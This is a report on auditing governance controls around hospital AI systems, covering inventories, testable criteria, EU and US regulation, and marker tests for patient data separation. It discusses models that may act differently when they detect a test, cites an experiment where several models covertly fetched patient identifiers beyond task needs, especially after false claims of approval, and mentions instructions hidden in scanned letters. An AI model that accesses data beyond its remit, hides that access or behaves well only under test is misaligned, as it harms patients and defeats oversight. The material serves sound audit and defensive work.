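# Auditing the Governance of Clinical AI Systems in Use

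## What a governance audit of clinical AI examines

A clinical AI system is software that uses a trained model and whose output enters patient care or the patient record. The term also covers the model's settings, its connections to other software and the people who work with it. A governance audit examines whether the controls an organisation claims to have for such a system exist and work, but does not measure how often the model is right. A control is a rule, technical barrier or human check meant to prevent or reveal a harmful event, such as a contract clause that forbids a vendor to train on patient notes, a firewall rule or a pharmacist's review of an order.

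### The systems and the people around them

Most American hospitals now run several of these systems at once. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals to an American Hospital Association survey run between April and October 2025. Of these hospitals, 81% used AI in some form. The most common tool, used by 73%, was the scribe, which records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the note. Risk scores, used by 70%, estimate from data in the record how an inpatient's condition will develop, for instance the chance of sepsis. Image readers, used by 55%, help to interpret scans and X-rays.

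*AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier tools by what happens to their output. A scribe or a risk score puts something on a screen for a person to read, while an agent acts on other software through programming interfaces, with little human involvement. A dosing error that would leave a flawed note if a scribe made it may therefore lead an agent to prepare medication orders before any clinician steps in. Evidence on agents is thin, since 20 of the 29 tabulated in the paper had no peer-reviewed evaluation and the other nine had only early observational, simulated or laboratory results.

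Their searches ended in October 2025, and vendors have since added features. Becker's Hospital Review's *CIOs weigh opportunity and risk of embedded EHR AI* reports that in February 2026 Oracle Health extended its agent to create orders for laboratory tests, imaging and prescriptions during a visit. Two days later Epic, the market leader in electronic health records (the databases that hold patients' charts), released a tool that drafts notes and suggests orders during the visit. TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion* describes another Epic product that lets hospitals build their own agents. By October, according to Landi's *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (2026), Epic's agents could also fetch information and perform tasks in other companies' applications. An agent's access therefore depends on which systems someone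 has connected to it, and those connections can change while the model stays the same.

The developers of clinical AI vary with the type of tool. Among hospitals with generative AI, the kind that writes text, 85% had tools from third-party companies, 61% from their electronic health record vendor and 29% from their own staff. For predictive AI, the record vendor was the most common source, at 74%. Richwine and colleagues suspect that "self-developed" mostly means a commercial model that the hospital has adapted, for example by writing prompts for it. Their figures show who developed the tools, but other companies may run them. For example, a hospital may buy an AI scribe from one company that rents its model from a second and its servers from a third. A doctor who opens the scribe with a button in the chart doesn't see these arrangements.

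Responsibility is also spread out within the hospital. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 74% of hospitals with predictive AI held more than one body accountable for evaluating it. These were most often a dedicated committee (66%) or department heads (60%), and least often IT staff (41%). They compare this to banking, where operations, risk managers and internal auditors each check a model. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, is less optimistic and describes an "accountability vacuum". The phrase refers to duties of validation, monitoring and correction that nobody has clearly assigned, or that somebody holds on paper but does not carry out, rather than to an absence of law.

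### Three questions

People tend to use "validated" to cover three separate questions: whether the model is accurate, whether it is still accurate with this hospital's patients and this year's testing and coding habits, and whether the claimed controls work. Answering one provides very little information about the next.

A developer can answer the first question with a trial or a validation study, but answering the second requires local data, collected repeatedly. Xu and colleagues cite Epic's sepsis model, whose alerts rose by 43% across 24 hospitals within three weeks of the first COVID-19 case, even though the number of patients in those hospitals fell by 35%. They interpret this as drift, the loss of accuracy as conditions move away from the training data. The remaining patients may well have been sicker, so alert counts alone cannot establish drift, but a jump this large is reason enough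 to check the model again.

Chang and colleagues report that in 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated it for accuracy, 74% had evaluated it for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored it after launch. The shares that had done so for most or all of their models were 71%, 57% and 58%. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) also asked how much of this evaluation used the hospital's own data. All of these results are self-reported, and a hospital could truthfully answer yes to every item on accuracy, bias and monitoring without ever having tried to make a system break one of its own rules.

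A hypothetical case shows why that matters. A vendor hosts a sepsis-scoring model for a hospital. Under the contract, the hospital sends twelve vital signs and laboratory results per patient, with a code in place of the name. During an interface upgrade, a technician restores a default setting, and the hospital starts sending the whole chart, including names and psychiatric notes. The model ignores the extra fields, so its scores do not change, the published validation still holds, and the monthly check against local outcomes finds no problem. The vendor receives these charts for eleven months, although the hospital tells patients that such records never leave the building.

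Measuring accuracy could not have caught this, because accuracy did not change. The purpose of a governance audit is to find governance gaps, which are differences between the control an organisation claims to have and the control that operates in practice.

### The medical algorithmic audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) is an early and careful account of structured auditing for medical AI. It adapts a procedure that Raji and colleagues designed for companies examining their own AI, and keeps its five stages.

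The auditor begins with scoping, which means writing down the intended use (which patients, which staff, what setting), the intended effect on care, and any outcome so bad that it should never occur. Next, in mapping, the auditor draws the system and the clinical task around it, then lists how each step could fail, with causes and consequences, a method engineers call failure modes and effects analysis. Each failure gets a risk priority number, which combines scores for severity, likelihood and the chance that existing checks would catch it in time. In Liu and colleagues' example audit of a hip-fracture detector, the auditor scored severity and likelihood from 1 to 4 each, but left out the detection score because staff could not easily have noticed most of the failures in their normal workflow. The number ranks risks against one another but does not measure safety, and Liu and colleagues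 warn against setting a pass mark on it.

The auditor then collects documents, datasets and either the model itself or a way to send it new cases. To test the model, the auditor reads through its errors for shared features, compares error rates between subgroups, and alters inputs to provoke failures. In the hip-fracture audit, the detector erred in 2.5% of cases overall. While reading the errors, the auditor noticed many abnormal bones and joints, such as those of patients with Paget's disease, so the auditor labelled all such cases in the dataset and found an error rate of 50% among them. In the last stage, reflection, the people responsible decide what to do, from retraining the model to withdrawing it. In the hip-fracture audit, they could exclude deformed hips from the intended use if further monitoring confirmed the problem.

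This method is hard to fault as a way of finding where a model goes wrong, and with local data it helps answer the second question as well as the first. It does little to answer the third. Its data flow diagram follows the data only from acquisition until the algorithm receives them, so it does not cover what a vendor keeps or reuses afterwards. The auditor records the model's version and earlier evaluations, but never has to show, for a particular patient, what the system received and what followed from its output. None of the five stages tests which other computers the system can reach.

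Authority gets more attention. Liu and colleagues list reduced autonomy and compulsory human verification among the possible remedies, and they recommend hard stops, which are minimum performance levels below which a hospital immediately takes the device out of use. They give no test of whether a system with reduced autonomy has lost the ability to act alone. This omission hardly matters for a fracture detector, because software that labels an X-ray has almost no authority to exceed, but it matters much more for software that queues up prescriptions.

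### Knowing how a model works and deciding what it may do

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that a hospital cannot avoid this work by insisting on a model whose inner workings experts can inspect. They accept that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace a model's outputs to structures inside it, can expose failures that benchmarks miss. They define the fallacy as making such evidence the decisive condition for putting a system to use.

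Their first premise is that competence is uneven across tasks that look alike. They cite a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex managerial problem, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it. Institutions should therefore approve a model for a particular use in a particular place, never in general. Their second premise is that institutions let surgeons operate without a theory of their cognition. Institutions require proof of competence in a defined role, monitor the surgeon's results, hold her liable and keep a procedure for withdrawing her licence. They conclude that inspecting a model is unnecessary where others can check its outputs independently, and insufficient where the model is well understood but has no monitoring or no accountable owner.

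They would put six conditions in its place. A deployment needs a defined domain, outputs that others can check, monitoring after release, a named accountable party, a route of appeal for those affected, and triggers for withdrawal set in advance. Each condition *v* counts as 1 if it is present and documented and as 0 if it is not, and the result is the lowest of the six:

VC_min = min(*v*₁, …, *v*₆)

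A single zero is enough to withhold permission, however high the other ratings are. They rate monitoring as the weak point in medicine, citing a review of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Only 62 of the devices had documents that contained a prospective study of performance after release. They offer the ratings as a diagnosis based on their own judgement, not as a measurement.

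The strongest reply is that a model might be deceptive, pursuing an objective its developers did not intend but behaving well whenever it detects a test. Good test results would then mean little, and inspecting the model's internals might be the only way to detect the problem. The worry has some basis. Konrad and colleagues cite work in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, scored 0.83 at distinguishing test transcripts from real ones, where 0.5 is chance and humans scored 0.92. They concede that inspection is plausibly the most direct signal of a deceptive objective, but argue that detecting a problem does not amount to controlling it. In one clinical study by Basu and colleagues, hazard detection from the model's internal representations scored 53 percentage points higher than the model's handling of those hazards in its output.

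The 53-point gap is evidence against trying to correct a model by looking inside it, but a gatekeeper who finds a deceptive objective can refuse the model without correcting it. In some cases, then, inspection findings may justify a veto rather than count as one stream of evidence among several. Few hospitals could exercise such a veto, however. Liu and colleagues note that outsiders rarely get access to a model's code and parameters, because developers guard them as intellectual property. Hospitals are left with the barriers around the model, and they need those barriers to hold whatever the model's objective is.

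A vendor's update can replace a hosted model overnight with a different one under the same name. Surgeons do not change this abruptly, so the comparison with a surgeon is also weak here, which is another reason to test the controls.

### Four tests and an invented assistant

Xu and colleagues conclude that oversight of agents has to cover the authority people delegate to them as well as the model's performance. Together, four tests cover that authority and the other matters missing from the 2022 audit. The tests come from separate proposals and do not form one established framework.

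To test data separation, auditors check whether each patient's data are kept apart from other patients' data, data for care from data for the vendor's own use, and text in the record from instructions to the model. For reconstruction, they check whether the hospital can establish from its records what the system received, produced and caused in one past case. For network containment, they check whether the system can reach, and be reached from, only the systems on an agreed list, paying particular attention to egress, the traffic that leaves the system or the hospital's network. For authority limits, they check whether anything enforces the limits on what the system may do without a person's approval.

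The example assistant used throughout is a vendor-hosted program that reads charts, drafts notes and proposes medication orders. It does roughly what the Oracle and Epic tools do, but its design and faults are fictional.

The system's data path starts when a doctor opens a patient's visit and presses a button. Software on the hospital's side gathers the medication list, allergies, recent laboratory results and past notes, including scanned letters from other clinics. It sends this text in a request outside the hospital's network to the vendor's servers. The vendor's software adds standing instructions on the format of the note and the drugs that may be proposed, then passes everything to a language model, which generates text and is run by a second company. The model returns a draft note and a proposed order, perhaps an antibiotic with dose and duration. The vendor's software writes a log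 entry and sends the note and order to the hospital, where the chart shows the note as a draft and the order as pending. The doctor reads them, changes what she wants and signs. Her signature releases the order to the pharmacy, which sends the drug to the nurse who gives it.

The hospital makes claims about each step of this path. It tells its board that each request contains only one patient's data, that the vendor doesn't reuse that data, and that the assistant cannot be made to treat a sentence in a scanned letter as a command. It also says that staff can retrieve any past request and its result, that the vendor's servers exchange traffic only with the hospital's gateway and the company that runs the model, and that the assistant can propose orders but not sign them.

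Any of these claims could be false even if the drafts are excellent. The last might be based on a permission in the record system that rejects signatures from the assistant's account, or only on a screen that doesn't show the assistant a button for signing, while the underlying interface would accept the command from anyone who sent it.

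## Listing the systems and fixing the criteria

To test a hospital's controls, an auditor needs a list of the AI systems in use and criteria precise enough that a system can fail them. Hospital policies are seldom that precise, and a list of AI systems quickly goes out of date.

### What an entry contains

*AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper that draws on talks with health systems, developers and regulators, recommends one central, searchable inventory of all the clinical AI tools in an organisation (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026). Each entry should give the tool's purpose, its intended users, the conditions of use and the person accountable for it. The paper also recommends two owners for each tool, one who knows the clinical work and one who knows the technology. A hospital that buys a tool from a vendor still needs its own technology owner, and some health systems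 appoint one from their IT staff.

British law already requires a narrower list. Since October 2024, regulations on medical radiation have made providers register any software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) gives the five compulsory fields: the company, the brand name, the current version, the year the software was first installed and the year the current version came into use. The College suggests that departments also list their other AI devices.

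Five fields are enough to find a product after a safety warning, but not enough for a governance audit. In one of the College's case studies, an AI tool's recall rate at a breast screening site tripled until it was flagging nearly half of all studies. The AI tool had not changed, but the hospital had upgraded the mammography machine's software, which changed the contrast of the images. An inventory that listed only the AI tool's version would have shown no change, so an entry should also record the software that feeds the tool.

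In IT Brew's *How to prepare for a healthcare AI audit*, hospital security chief Jason Elrod says he cares less about whether a product is labeled AI than about what data it can access, what other systems it can reach and what actions it can take. An entry covering these points for the example assistant might read as follows.

| Field | Entry for the example assistant |
|---|---|
| Owners | Head of outpatient medicine (clinical use); an integration engineer (technology) |
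| Versions | Vendor's software, language model, standing instructions and record system, each with a date |
| Purpose | Drafting visit notes and proposing medication orders for adult outpatients |
| Data | Medication list, allergies, a year of laboratory results, past notes and scanned letters, but no psychotherapy notes |
| Connections | Hospital gateway, vendor's servers, the company that runs the model, the record system's interface |
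| Permitted actions | Read the open patient's chart, save a draft note, place a pending order |
| Review date | The day on which access ends unless the owners renew it |

An auditor can check every line of an inventory entry against a source outside the inventory. For example, the permitted actions should match the permissions of the assistant's account in the record system. The model's version is harder to verify, because the company that runs the model can replace it without changing anything in the hospital. The College advises departments to ask suppliers how they announce updates and whether they recheck performance afterwards. Unless the contract requires the supplier to announce a change of model, the version recorded in the inventory is a guess.

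### Systems that the list misses

Inova, a health system in Virginia, has about 70 AI features in production and adds 12 or more a month, according to its chief data and AI officer, Jon McManus, in TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. At that pace, the list would pass 200 within a year. Mount Sinai in New York has more than 100 live uses, about a third of them developed in-house. The totals aren't comparable because Inova counts features and Mount Sinai counts uses.

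Inova used to track its systems in spreadsheets and Word documents. Both organisations are now moving to a platform from the company Signal 1, which combines the inventory with monitoring. Inova praises the platform but also helps to develop it, so it is not a disinterested source. McManus says that a standard set of measures covers about 95% of what is usually needed to monitor an application. TechTarget describes these measures as covering performance, fairness and safety. Even if a hospital lists and monitors every system this way, it may not know whether any of them can sign a prescription.

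Some AI systems are missing from the inventory because the hospital never bought them separately. A vendor adds a summarising function to software the hospital already has, an administrator switches it on during an upgrade, and no purchase request reaches the committee that reviews AI. The new functions that Oracle and Epic released in 2026 could arrive this way. The inventory should therefore list functions rather than products, and the hospital should ask its vendors at each upgrade for a list of AI functions and whether each is on or off. Better still, the contract can require vendors to deliver new AI functions switched off.

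Pilots cause a different problem because they were once approved. Suppose six doctors try the example assistant for eight weeks. To track down an error, an engineer lets the assistant's account read every chart in the hospital instead of only the open one. The doctors like the assistant, and nobody ends the trial. A year later forty doctors use it, and the account can still read every chart. A search for unapproved software would miss this, since the committee's minutes record an approval. The review date in the table is meant for this case, but it works only if the account is disabled on that day. An auditor can list the pilots from the past two years and check which accounts are still active.

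Staff also use AI tools without asking anyone, and these tools are often called shadow AI. Kevin Dunnahoo, who directs healthcare technology audits at the consultancy Protiviti, told IT Brew that this is the biggest problem at present. Several companies sell products that can detect AI use from patterns in network traffic, such as when a clinician opens an unapproved chatbot on a hospital computer. These products can miss camera glasses connected to a doctor's own phone, because that traffic may not cross the hospital's network. No auditor can certify that shadow AI is absent, so Dunnahoo's auditors examine how the organisation watches for it and how it tells staff what they may use.

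An auditor can check the inventory of systems that connect to the hospital's own software against records that other departments already keep, such as invoices, vendors' release notes and the list of record-system accounts that belong to programs rather than people. If 31 such accounts can read charts and only 24 match an inventory entry, someone has to explain the other seven. Some will be ordinary software without any AI. This comparison won't find chatbots that staff use in a browser tab, and asking staff through anonymous questions is probably a better way to find those.

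### Turning a policy sentence into a criterion

Patient Safety Learning's *From principles to practice* (2026), a summary of a study in *BMJ Digital Health and AI*, describes healthcare organisations as struggling to put ethical principles into practice. Part of the difficulty is how people write policies. A testable criterion states what to examine, how to examine it, what counts as a pass and who owns the criterion, and most policy sentences lack at least two of these.

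The sentence "The assistant uses only the patient information it needs" doesn't specify what the assistant needs or where an auditor would look. The auditor can check the requests that the hospital's software sends to the vendor against the inventory's list of permitted data. To do this, the auditor sets up twenty invented patients in a test copy of the record system that has the same settings as the live one. The auditor writes a distinctive nonsense phrase into each patient's psychotherapy notes, which the list excludes, then presses the assistant's button for each patient and searches the outgoing requests. The system passes if none of the phrases appears in any of the twenty requests. The integration engineer owns the criterion and has to explain and repair a failure. The hospital in the earlier sepsis example would have failed a test like this the first time anyone ran it after the upgrade.

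A hospital could satisfy "All AI activity is logged and available for review" with a log that nobody can search. A more testable criterion might cover the medication orders that the assistant proposed and doctors signed in November. The auditor draws ten of these orders at random and asks for the request, the model's output and the signed order in each case, which is less than a full decision record but enough for a start. The sample comes from the pharmacy's records rather than the vendor's log, because an order missing from the log could never be drawn. The hospital passes if its staff produce all thirty items within two working days, and the health records manager is the owner of the criterion. If the pharmacy can't tell which orders began as the assistant's proposals, the auditor records that as a finding.

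The hospital also states that "a clinician approves every medication order". This makes one claim about software, that the assistant cannot sign orders, and another about people, that doctors consider what they sign. The claims need separate criteria because the hospital could fully meet one and completely fail the other. The software test covers the assistant's account. A tester uses a test copy of the record system with the live permissions and sends a signing command directly to its interface, bypassing the screen. The system passes if it rejects the command and logs the attempt. The owner is the administrator who sets permissions. Testing the claim about doctors requires watching how they respond to bad proposals.

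The auditor and the owner should agree on the pass condition before anyone runs the test, because afterwards it's too easy to argue that nine orders out of ten is quite good. They should also agree on what triggers a repeat, such as a new version, a new connection or a change in permissions. A single named owner matters because, when several bodies share responsibility, each may assume that another is dealing with a failure.

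### European law and the date for medical devices

Many criteria come from the hospital's own promises, and others come from law, accreditation standards and outside guidance. Law binds a hospital whether or not it agrees. Accreditation is technically voluntary, but American hospitals commonly rely on it to qualify for Medicare payments. Guidance is not binding until a hospital adopts it or writes it into a vendor contract, and a vendor that does not follow guidance written into its contract can be in breach.

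The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets its most detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the output, override it and stop the system. Under Article 19, vendors must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system, and requires them to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it.

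The deployer's duty to keep logs also covers only logs under its control. The example assistant's vendor writes the log, so the hospital might have nothing to keep, and the vendor could lawfully delete its copy after six months unless another law requires it to keep the log longer. A patient may complain two years later, so a hospital that tells its board it can retrieve any past request needs a contract that requires the vendor to keep logs for longer.

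None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as hiring and education. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which covers AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The law firm Cooley (2026) gives the earlier dates as August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. Many web pages still give the old Annex III date.

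Medical devices fall under Annex I, so their date is 2 August 2028. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* (2026) describes the European Parliament's March 2026 amendments, which would have moved product laws from Section A of the annex, where the Act applies directly, to Section B, where it mostly works through the product law. The final text moved only machinery. The trade association MedTech Europe (2026), which had lobbied for a single route through device law, conceded in May that devices had won no exemption. Team-NB, the association of the bodies that certify devices, confirms that the Act's requirements still apply directly to devices.

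The Annex I category covers only devices that need certification by an outside body. Software that proposes a drug and dose for a particular patient probably needs this certification, while a program that only drafts notes may not be a device. IPN notes that some devices may fall under Annex III instead, which would bring their date forward to December 2027. Annex III includes emergency patient triage.

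A large exemption covers systems already on the market when the duties begin. They come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Cooley reads the exemption as applying to a product model rather than to each copy, so a vendor may keep selling an unchanged model. A private hospital that installs an assistant in 2027 could in principle run it for years with no statutory duty to keep logs. The exemption does not define how many updates a language model can receive before its design has changed "significantly".

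The route for devices may change again before 2028. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), a Commission proposal of December 2025 would make device law the primary framework. On 3 December 2026 the Parliament's public health committee supported removing duplicate requirements for devices that use AI, according to the Romanian news article *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* (Calea Europeană). The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027 (Council of the EU, 2026). An auditor can safely write criteria on logs and overrides now, but should treat the article numbers as provisional.

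### American law after HTI-5

Several federal agencies share oversight of clinical AI in the United States. Joyce and colleagues list the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the health department's Office for Civil Rights and its Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). They note that many documentation tools fall outside the FDA's authority, or outside federal regulation altogether.

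Privacy law still applies to a documentation tool that handles patients' data. Under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, a vendor that processes identifiable records for a hospital may use them only as its contract and the law permit. But the contract may allow the vendor to de-identify the records and then use them for its own purposes, because HIPAA does not govern properly de-identified data. An auditor testing the claim that the vendor "doesn't reuse patient data" should first check the contract for such a clause. HIPAA's Security Rule also requires hospitals and vendors to analyse risks, control access and record activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, but it does not specify what a log of an AI system's output must contain.

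In January 2025 the health department proposed a much more specific Security Rule. Organisations would have to keep an inventory of their technology and a map of their network, update both at least once a year, divide the network into segments and audit their own compliance every year. Before citing any of these requirements as a legal duty, an auditor should confirm that a final rule exists and check which of them it kept.

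Proposed rules can shrink a good deal before they become final, as happened with ONC's certification rules. ONC certifies electronic health record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. Its HTI-1 rule of 2023 required developers of certified software to disclose up to 31 "source attributes" for predictive tools they supplied, including the training data, fairness tests, outside validation and update schedule, and to manage each tool's risks, including those to security and privacy. In December 2025 ONC proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and cut these disclosures. The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria. But The Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) confirms that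 it does drop the source attributes and the duty to manage risks. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, and some parts follow on 1 January 2027.

ONC justified removing the disclosures by arguing that they had no demonstrated clinical utility and did not fit the government's policy of deregulation. The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that the health department expects the whole rule to save more than $1.5 billion, but this figure doesn't show what the disclosures alone cost. Before the rule was final, Michael Craige, a company founder, argued against removal in The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). In his view, the disclosures were mainly for purchasing officers and quality committees, who needed them to compare vendors, rather than for clinicians at the bedside.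 Without them, he argued, each hospital has to investigate every tool itself. According to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026), the American Hospital Association also asked ONC to keep the disclosures, along with 13 privacy and security criteria. ONC kept the privacy and security criteria.

Craige is more convincing about who the disclosures were for, since low use by clinicians would not show that buyers had no use for them, but he gives no figures on how often buyers did use them. Losing the disclosures has a limited effect on a governance audit. The disclosed attributes covered how developers had built and tested a model, not the hospital's own controls. They would have helped to fill in the inventory, but a hospital can still demand the same information in its purchase contracts. The surviving security criteria, which include access control and protected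 audit logs in the record software, matter more to the audit's tests. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) adds that developers of predictive tools may still have duties under customer contracts, FDA requirements and nondiscrimination law.

### Accreditation, guidance and registers

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and academic group. Hospitals can ignore the guidance without losing their accreditation. It recommends that a hospital's agreements with vendors define permitted uses of data, forbid re-identification and give the hospital a right to audit. The right to audit is worth having whatever else the hospital adopts, because most of the example assistant runs on other companies'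 computers.

In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance covers imaging devices but excludes language-model tools, so it would not apply to the example assistant. The College does warn that the platform supplier, rather than the model's maker, may keep the audit trail, and it tells departments to establish who does what. For scribes, NHS England runs a registry in which suppliers certify their own compliance with national requirements. An entry shows only that the supplier has made a declaration, so the hospital still has to test whether it is true.

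California's Assembly Bill 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol in a public state register. A California hospital should check whether the bill became law before hiring an auditor. Such a register would not give the hospital criteria for assessing its AI systems.

| Source of criteria | Force in December 2026 | Tests it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law, but for most AI medical devices not applicable until August 2028 | Reconstruction and authority limits; network containment only through a general cybersecurity duty |
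| HIPAA privacy and security rules | Law | Data separation; reconstruction and authority limits in part, through activity records and access rights |
| HIPAA Security Rule changes | Proposal of January 2025; check for a final rule | Network containment |
| US certification criteria after HTI-5 | Condition for certified record software | Reconstruction and authority limits, inside the record system only |
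| UK medical radiation regulations | Law | None of the four; they require an inventory |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Voluntary | Data separation |
| Royal College of Radiologists guidance | Voluntary | Reconstruction in part, through version records and audit trails |
| NHS England scribe registry | Suppliers' own declarations | Data separation, on paper |

Network containment has the weakest support. HIPAA's general security duties are relevant, but no binding rule in the table specifies which computers a clinical AI system may reach. To hold the vendor to what the example hospital has told its board about network traffic, the hospital needs a contract that lists the permitted connections and gives it the right to test compliance.

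## Testing data separation

The example hospital made its board three promises about data: each request will include only one patient's data, the vendor will not reuse the data, and the AI system will not follow instructions that appear in scanned letters. An auditor has to test these promises separately, because a vendor could keep each patient's data separate and still train a model on all of it.

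### Between patients and between hospitals

Answering a request does not change a language model, so the model carries nothing over from one patient to the next. When one patient's data appear in another's draft, the cause is usually the software around the model, which holds data in several places. A session holds the text gathered for the current visit. A cache keeps recent results for reuse. A search index stores past notes so they can be retrieved by meaning, and the assistant's memory contains whatever it has saved for later, such as a doctor's preferred phrasing.

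A cache can mix up patients when the label on each stored result has too little detail to tell them apart. If the assistant files each draft under only the doctor's name and the appointment time, a paediatrician who sees twins at half past ten gets the first child's note for the second. She may well not notice, because the twins share a surname, a birth date and much of their history.

Search indexes have a similar weakness. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a search about one person can return another person's notes when the index pools many people's notes. The survey cites experiments with synthetic users in which any one of three fixes stopped this: splitting the index by user, filtering by owner, or checking who owned the returned text.

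Such checks can be applied at the wrong level. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports tests of a live service that stores memories for AI agents. Customers could divide their agents into groups, and an agent with a low trust level was not supposed to read another group's entries. When such an agent requested an entry by its number, the service returned it every time, because the code checked only that the agent and the entry belonged to the same customer. Searches separated the groups better, but about 44% still returned another group's entry. After a repair, low-trust agents got nothing in 36 attempts. A hospital system with the same fault would keep other hospitals out but let a session on one patient fetch any other patient's notes.

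The auditor should also ask whether each client hospital has its own database and encryption keys, or whether all the hospitals share one data store with a filter to separate their records. A filter does not protect the records once an intruder controls the servers. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *PHIPA Decision 284* (2025) concerns a ransomware attack on a network that one IT provider ran for five hospitals and a clinic. The attackers copied records of hundreds of thousands of patients. No AI was involved, but a vendor that hosts an assistant for many hospitals is a similar target.

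In *The Missing Layer*, Kumar and Jha (2026) argue that AI oversight lacks specifications that software can check, and they write one for a medication-dosing adviser as an illustration. Its patient-isolation rule could serve as a pass condition. Under this rule, queries from a clinician's session on one patient must never contain information about another, even if a chart note contains text that looks like an instruction. The rule is useful because it limits what the queries contain rather than how the model behaves.

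Kumar and Jha have not measured whether anyone can enforce the rule. Software can compare the patient number on a record with the session's, but it can't reliably tell when a sentence without a name describes someone else. The rule also has no exceptions, although a newborn's chart properly contains the mother's blood group and infections. For the example assistant, a workable version of the rule is that no request, draft or order for one test patient contains anything planted in another's chart, except information shared through links the hospital has listed beforehand.

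### A marker test on the example assistant

The criterion for psychotherapy notes used twenty invented patients with nonsense phrases in their charts as markers. The same method can show whether different patients' data mix if auditors add more markers and search for them in more places.

1. The auditor creates 20 invented patients in the hospital's test copy of the record system. The vendor opens a second test account, set up as if for another hospital, with 20 more.
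2. Each patient gets a different marker in each of five sources: the medication list, the allergies, the comments on laboratory results, a past note and a scanned letter. The auditor lists all 200 markers in a register and checks that none already occurs in the hospital's data.
3. Doctors use the assistant normally, but in an order that gives mixing a chance. They open two patients in quick succession, work on two patients at the same moment from two computers, and return to a chart after an interruption. Some pairs of patients share a surname or a rare disease, since a search index is most likely to confuse those.
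4. The auditor looks for each marker where it belongs, in its own patient's request. If it isn't there, either the marker never entered the system or the search doesn't work, and finding nothing elsewhere would mean very little.
5. The auditor then searches the requests, drafts and orders of the other 39 patients, the assistant's stored memory, and the vendor's logs, error reports and data exports.
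6. From a session on one patient, a tester asks the vendor's storage for another patient's entries, both by search and by number. In the shared-memory tests, searches missed about a seventh of the entries that an agent was allowed to see, so a search that finds nothing may simply have failed.

The markers should look like ordinary chart text. A cleaning step might remove a string of random capitals before it reaches the places where real data go, but a mention of a dog called Pembrick in the social history will probably get through. Using a different marker for each source also lets engineers tell which source leaked when they find a marker.

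Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, used markers of this kind in a much larger experiment. They replaced the names, birth dates, addresses and other identifiers of 100 synthetic patients with invented values in the same format. Five language models worked on nine tasks. Four of the tasks, such as checking a date of birth, required identifiers, and the other five, such as staging kidney disease, did not. The models could call one tool that returned identifiers and two that returned only clinical data. Across 374,000 trials, they varied the strictness of the written privacy policy and the pressure in the user's request.

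Three of the models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus) sometimes fetched identifiers for tasks that didn't need them, under every policy. Under the strictest policy they did so in 1.3% to 6.7% of trials, and in 48% to 93% of those cases no marker appeared in the final answer. An auditor who searched only the answers would have missed at least about half of the unnecessary access. Claude Opus 4.8 never fetched identifiers unnecessarily, and GPT-5.5 stopped once it had a written policy against it.

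Most of the requests in the experiment were deliberately manipulative, so these rates do not describe normal use. With a plain request and an explicit policy, none of the three weaker models made a hidden access. When the user falsely claimed that all tool use had been approved, these models fetched identifiers in 43% to 76% of trials, averaged over the policy levels. The auditor should therefore add some sessions in which a tester falsely claims approval, and search the log of what the assistant read as well as what it wrote.

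If the whole test finds no misplaced markers, that is strong evidence against faults that occur every time a particular situation arises, such as the cache label that confuses twins, provided that the test sessions included that situation. It is weaker evidence against rare faults. If a fault affects a share *p* of visits, the chance of seeing none in *n* visits is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*. After 200 clean visits, the true rate could still be 1.5%, or 15 mixed charts a day at a thousand visits a day. This estimate assumes that the test visits resemble real ones.

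String searches also miss paraphrases. A search for the dog's name won't find "has a pet", so the auditor should plant some distinctive facts, such as an allergy to an invented antiseptic, and look for them by reading a sample of the drafts. Search indexes often store notes as lists of numbers, which the auditor can test only by querying the index itself. The auditor also can't search a log that the vendor doesn't mention.

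### What the vendor keeps

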